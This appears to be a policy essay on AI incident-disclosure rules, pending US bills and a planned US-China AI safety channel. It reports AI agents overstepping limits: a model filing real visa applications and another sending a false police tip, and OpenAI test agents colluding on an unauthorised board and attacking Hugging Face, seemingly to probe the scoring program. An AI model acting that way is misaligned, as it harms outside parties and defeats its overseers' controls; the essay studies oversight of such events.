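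Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern thinks Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting concessions now.

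### "Immediately", but after what?

In October 2026, without waiting for Congress, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the force then put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

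The guidance defines a "control incident" as an incident where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider's malicious instructions were the main cause. The guidance also covers near misses.

Two cases Anthropic disclosed that month show how long an incident can go unnoticed. One of its models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the false tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

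A 72-hour deadline counted from discovery would have brought the Philadelphia report forward by a few days at most. The two months before discovery were lost because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the event. Counting from the event would not help, since a company cannot report what it does not know about. Better monitoring would shorten the delay more than a stricter deadline would.

### The US-China channel

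All of these reports go to a company's own government. H.R. 9477 allows Commerce to share them with other American agencies, including intelligence agencies, but does not provide for telling other countries. That would require a separate arrangement, which the United States and China have begun to make.

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two governments had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

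The channel will therefore have an incident trigger, like the US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971. The planned exchange on testing covers methods, so neither government would have to reveal how its country's models scored. The exchange could still be useful, as the 1988 US-Soviet trials of nuclear-test measurement were, because governments that test models in similar ways would more easily interpret each other's warnings later.

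The governments had said in September that their next exchange on AI would take place by November. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is uncertain whether the planned exchange between officials took place.

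The governments have also said little publicly about the channel's working rules. The 1988 launch agreement specifies a triggering event, a deadline and an office at each end. For AI, the American side has spoken only of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On the day of the summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details were still to come.

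"Serious" could mean that people were hurt, that a model attacked the other country's networks, or that a company lost control of a model without any outside effect. "Its models" is ambiguous too. Chinese companies have released many models that anyone can download, and if a criminal in a third country used one for an attack, Beijing might reasonably deny that the incident was China's to report. If hackers stole an American model's weights and Washington suspected China, it would hardly want to send Beijing a full account. The governments would also have to decide whether "incident" covers the discovery of a dangerous capability, which the ordinary meaning of the word does not.

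Trump's attitude makes a more detailed agreement unlikely for now. Veja reports that he told the Shenzhen summit the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Xi called for closer coordination.

### Proposals that go beyond alerts

Daley would have developers' large training runs declared in advance, with the same advantages and weaknesses as other duties based on compute.

A draft agreement by researchers at MIRI would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to be declared. An international body would monitor the declared runs and could pause one if the model showed worrying capabilities. The developer would not have to announce that its model had become dangerous, because the body's inspectors would check for this themselves. However, the limit is about a twentieth of the estimated compute used for GPT-4, so members would have to give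 up training models of that size, which is a large sacrifice for a government that wants only a warning of danger.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something less drastic in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Evaluators present during a model's development could learn of a new ability at about the same time as the developer and see whether the developer had tested properly. The verifier in H.R. 9925 would have a similar role. But a foreign government would benefit only if the evaluators reported to it or to an international body it trusted. China would probably not take an American evaluator's silence as proof that an American model was harmless, and American companies would be reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators.

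Governments can also exchange notices they cannot check, as they will if the US-China channel remains an alert system. Such a confidence-building measure takes few resources, and it can work when the sender wants the other side to believe the message. Russia had this motive when it told Washington about the Oreshnik launch in 2024. A country whose AI agents had accidentally broken into a foreign power station would also want the foreign government to know that the break-in was not an attack. The recipient might still wonder whether the sender was passing off an attack as an accident. Logs of what the agents did could help settle this, so the federal guidance on preserving such records may also matter abroad.

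Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI arms control would be a mistake. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme gives their scepticism some support, and software is easier to hide than a fermentation plant. A country that limited its own training while a rival cheated could fall behind in a technology with great military value. This danger is serious for an agreement like MIRI's but much smaller for incident notices, which don't require either side to stop any training. Notices still carry some risk, since a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped its controls could help the recipient find weaknesses in the sender's systems.

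### Four notices for two events

The events of July and August 2026 show how much these notices would differ in practice. In July, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that, in its words, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The evaluation involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face's real systems.

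METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and said so publicly the next day.

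In the other event, OpenAI could not rule out on 6 August that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model did.

Suppose a treaty had required four kinds of notice, and the American government had passed each one to a foreign government on the day it arrived. Notices of training runs and evaluations are due before the activity starts. A capability notice is due seven days after the developer's finding, and an incident notice is due 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

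| Notice | Hugging Face attack | Astra's Critical designation |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | OpenAI is training a large model. Date unknown. | OpenAI is training a large model. Date unknown. |
| Evaluation | OpenAI will test an unreleased model's hacking ability. Exact date unknown, by 11 July at the latest. | OpenAI will test Astra's hacking ability. Exact date unknown, by 6 August at the latest. |
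| Capability | OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity. By 12 February for GPT-5.3-Codex, date unknown for the model in the test. | Critical not ruled out, by 13 August. Critical reached, by 8 September if OpenAI decided on the day it announced this. |
| Incident | OpenAI's agents have probably broken into another company. By 23 July. | Nothing, because no incident occurred. |

The run notices would have been almost useless for telling these events apart, because each would have given the size of a planned run months or perhaps longer before anyone knew what the model could do. They could have helped a foreign government decide which developers to watch, but it would have watched OpenAI anyway.

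Only the evaluation notice could have informed a foreign government of the test before the Hugging Face attack. It would not have warned of the break-in, because OpenAI did not expect one. It would have been useful after 16 July, when the attack was public but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. A government that suspected a hostile state could have searched recent notices, found a large hacking test with matching dates, and asked Washington about it. Launch notices help radar crews in much the same way. But if every developer announced every cyber test, officials might receive dozens of notices a month and stop reading them closely.

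Only the capability notice would have reported the finding about Astra. If a developer had to report as soon as it could not rule out the capability, a foreign government would have had three weeks' notice before the release to prepare its own networks. If the developer had to report only a firm finding, the notice could have arrived as late as 8 September, five days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

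The incident notice would have been clear about Hugging Face but late, because by 23 July the attack had been over for ten days. With H.R. 9477's seven-day deadline, the notice could have arrived on 27 July, and with California's 15-day deadline, on 4 August. In both cases OpenAI's public announcements came before the treaty deadlines, so a foreign government could have learned the main facts from the news on 21 July and 7 August. A duty would have mattered more if OpenAI had preferred to stay silent.

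It is also doubtful whether existing rules and bills would have required an incident report. California's law would not have, because nobody was hurt. H.R. 9925 covers loss of control even if nobody is injured. 700 agents attacking the wrong target seems to qualify, but the bill does not define "loss of control". H.R. 9477 exempts behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act if it were. OpenAI had asked its agents to find and exploit weaknesses, but not in another company's systems, so the exemption probably would not apply.

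Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill requires reports only of incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test of a model that OpenAI had not released.
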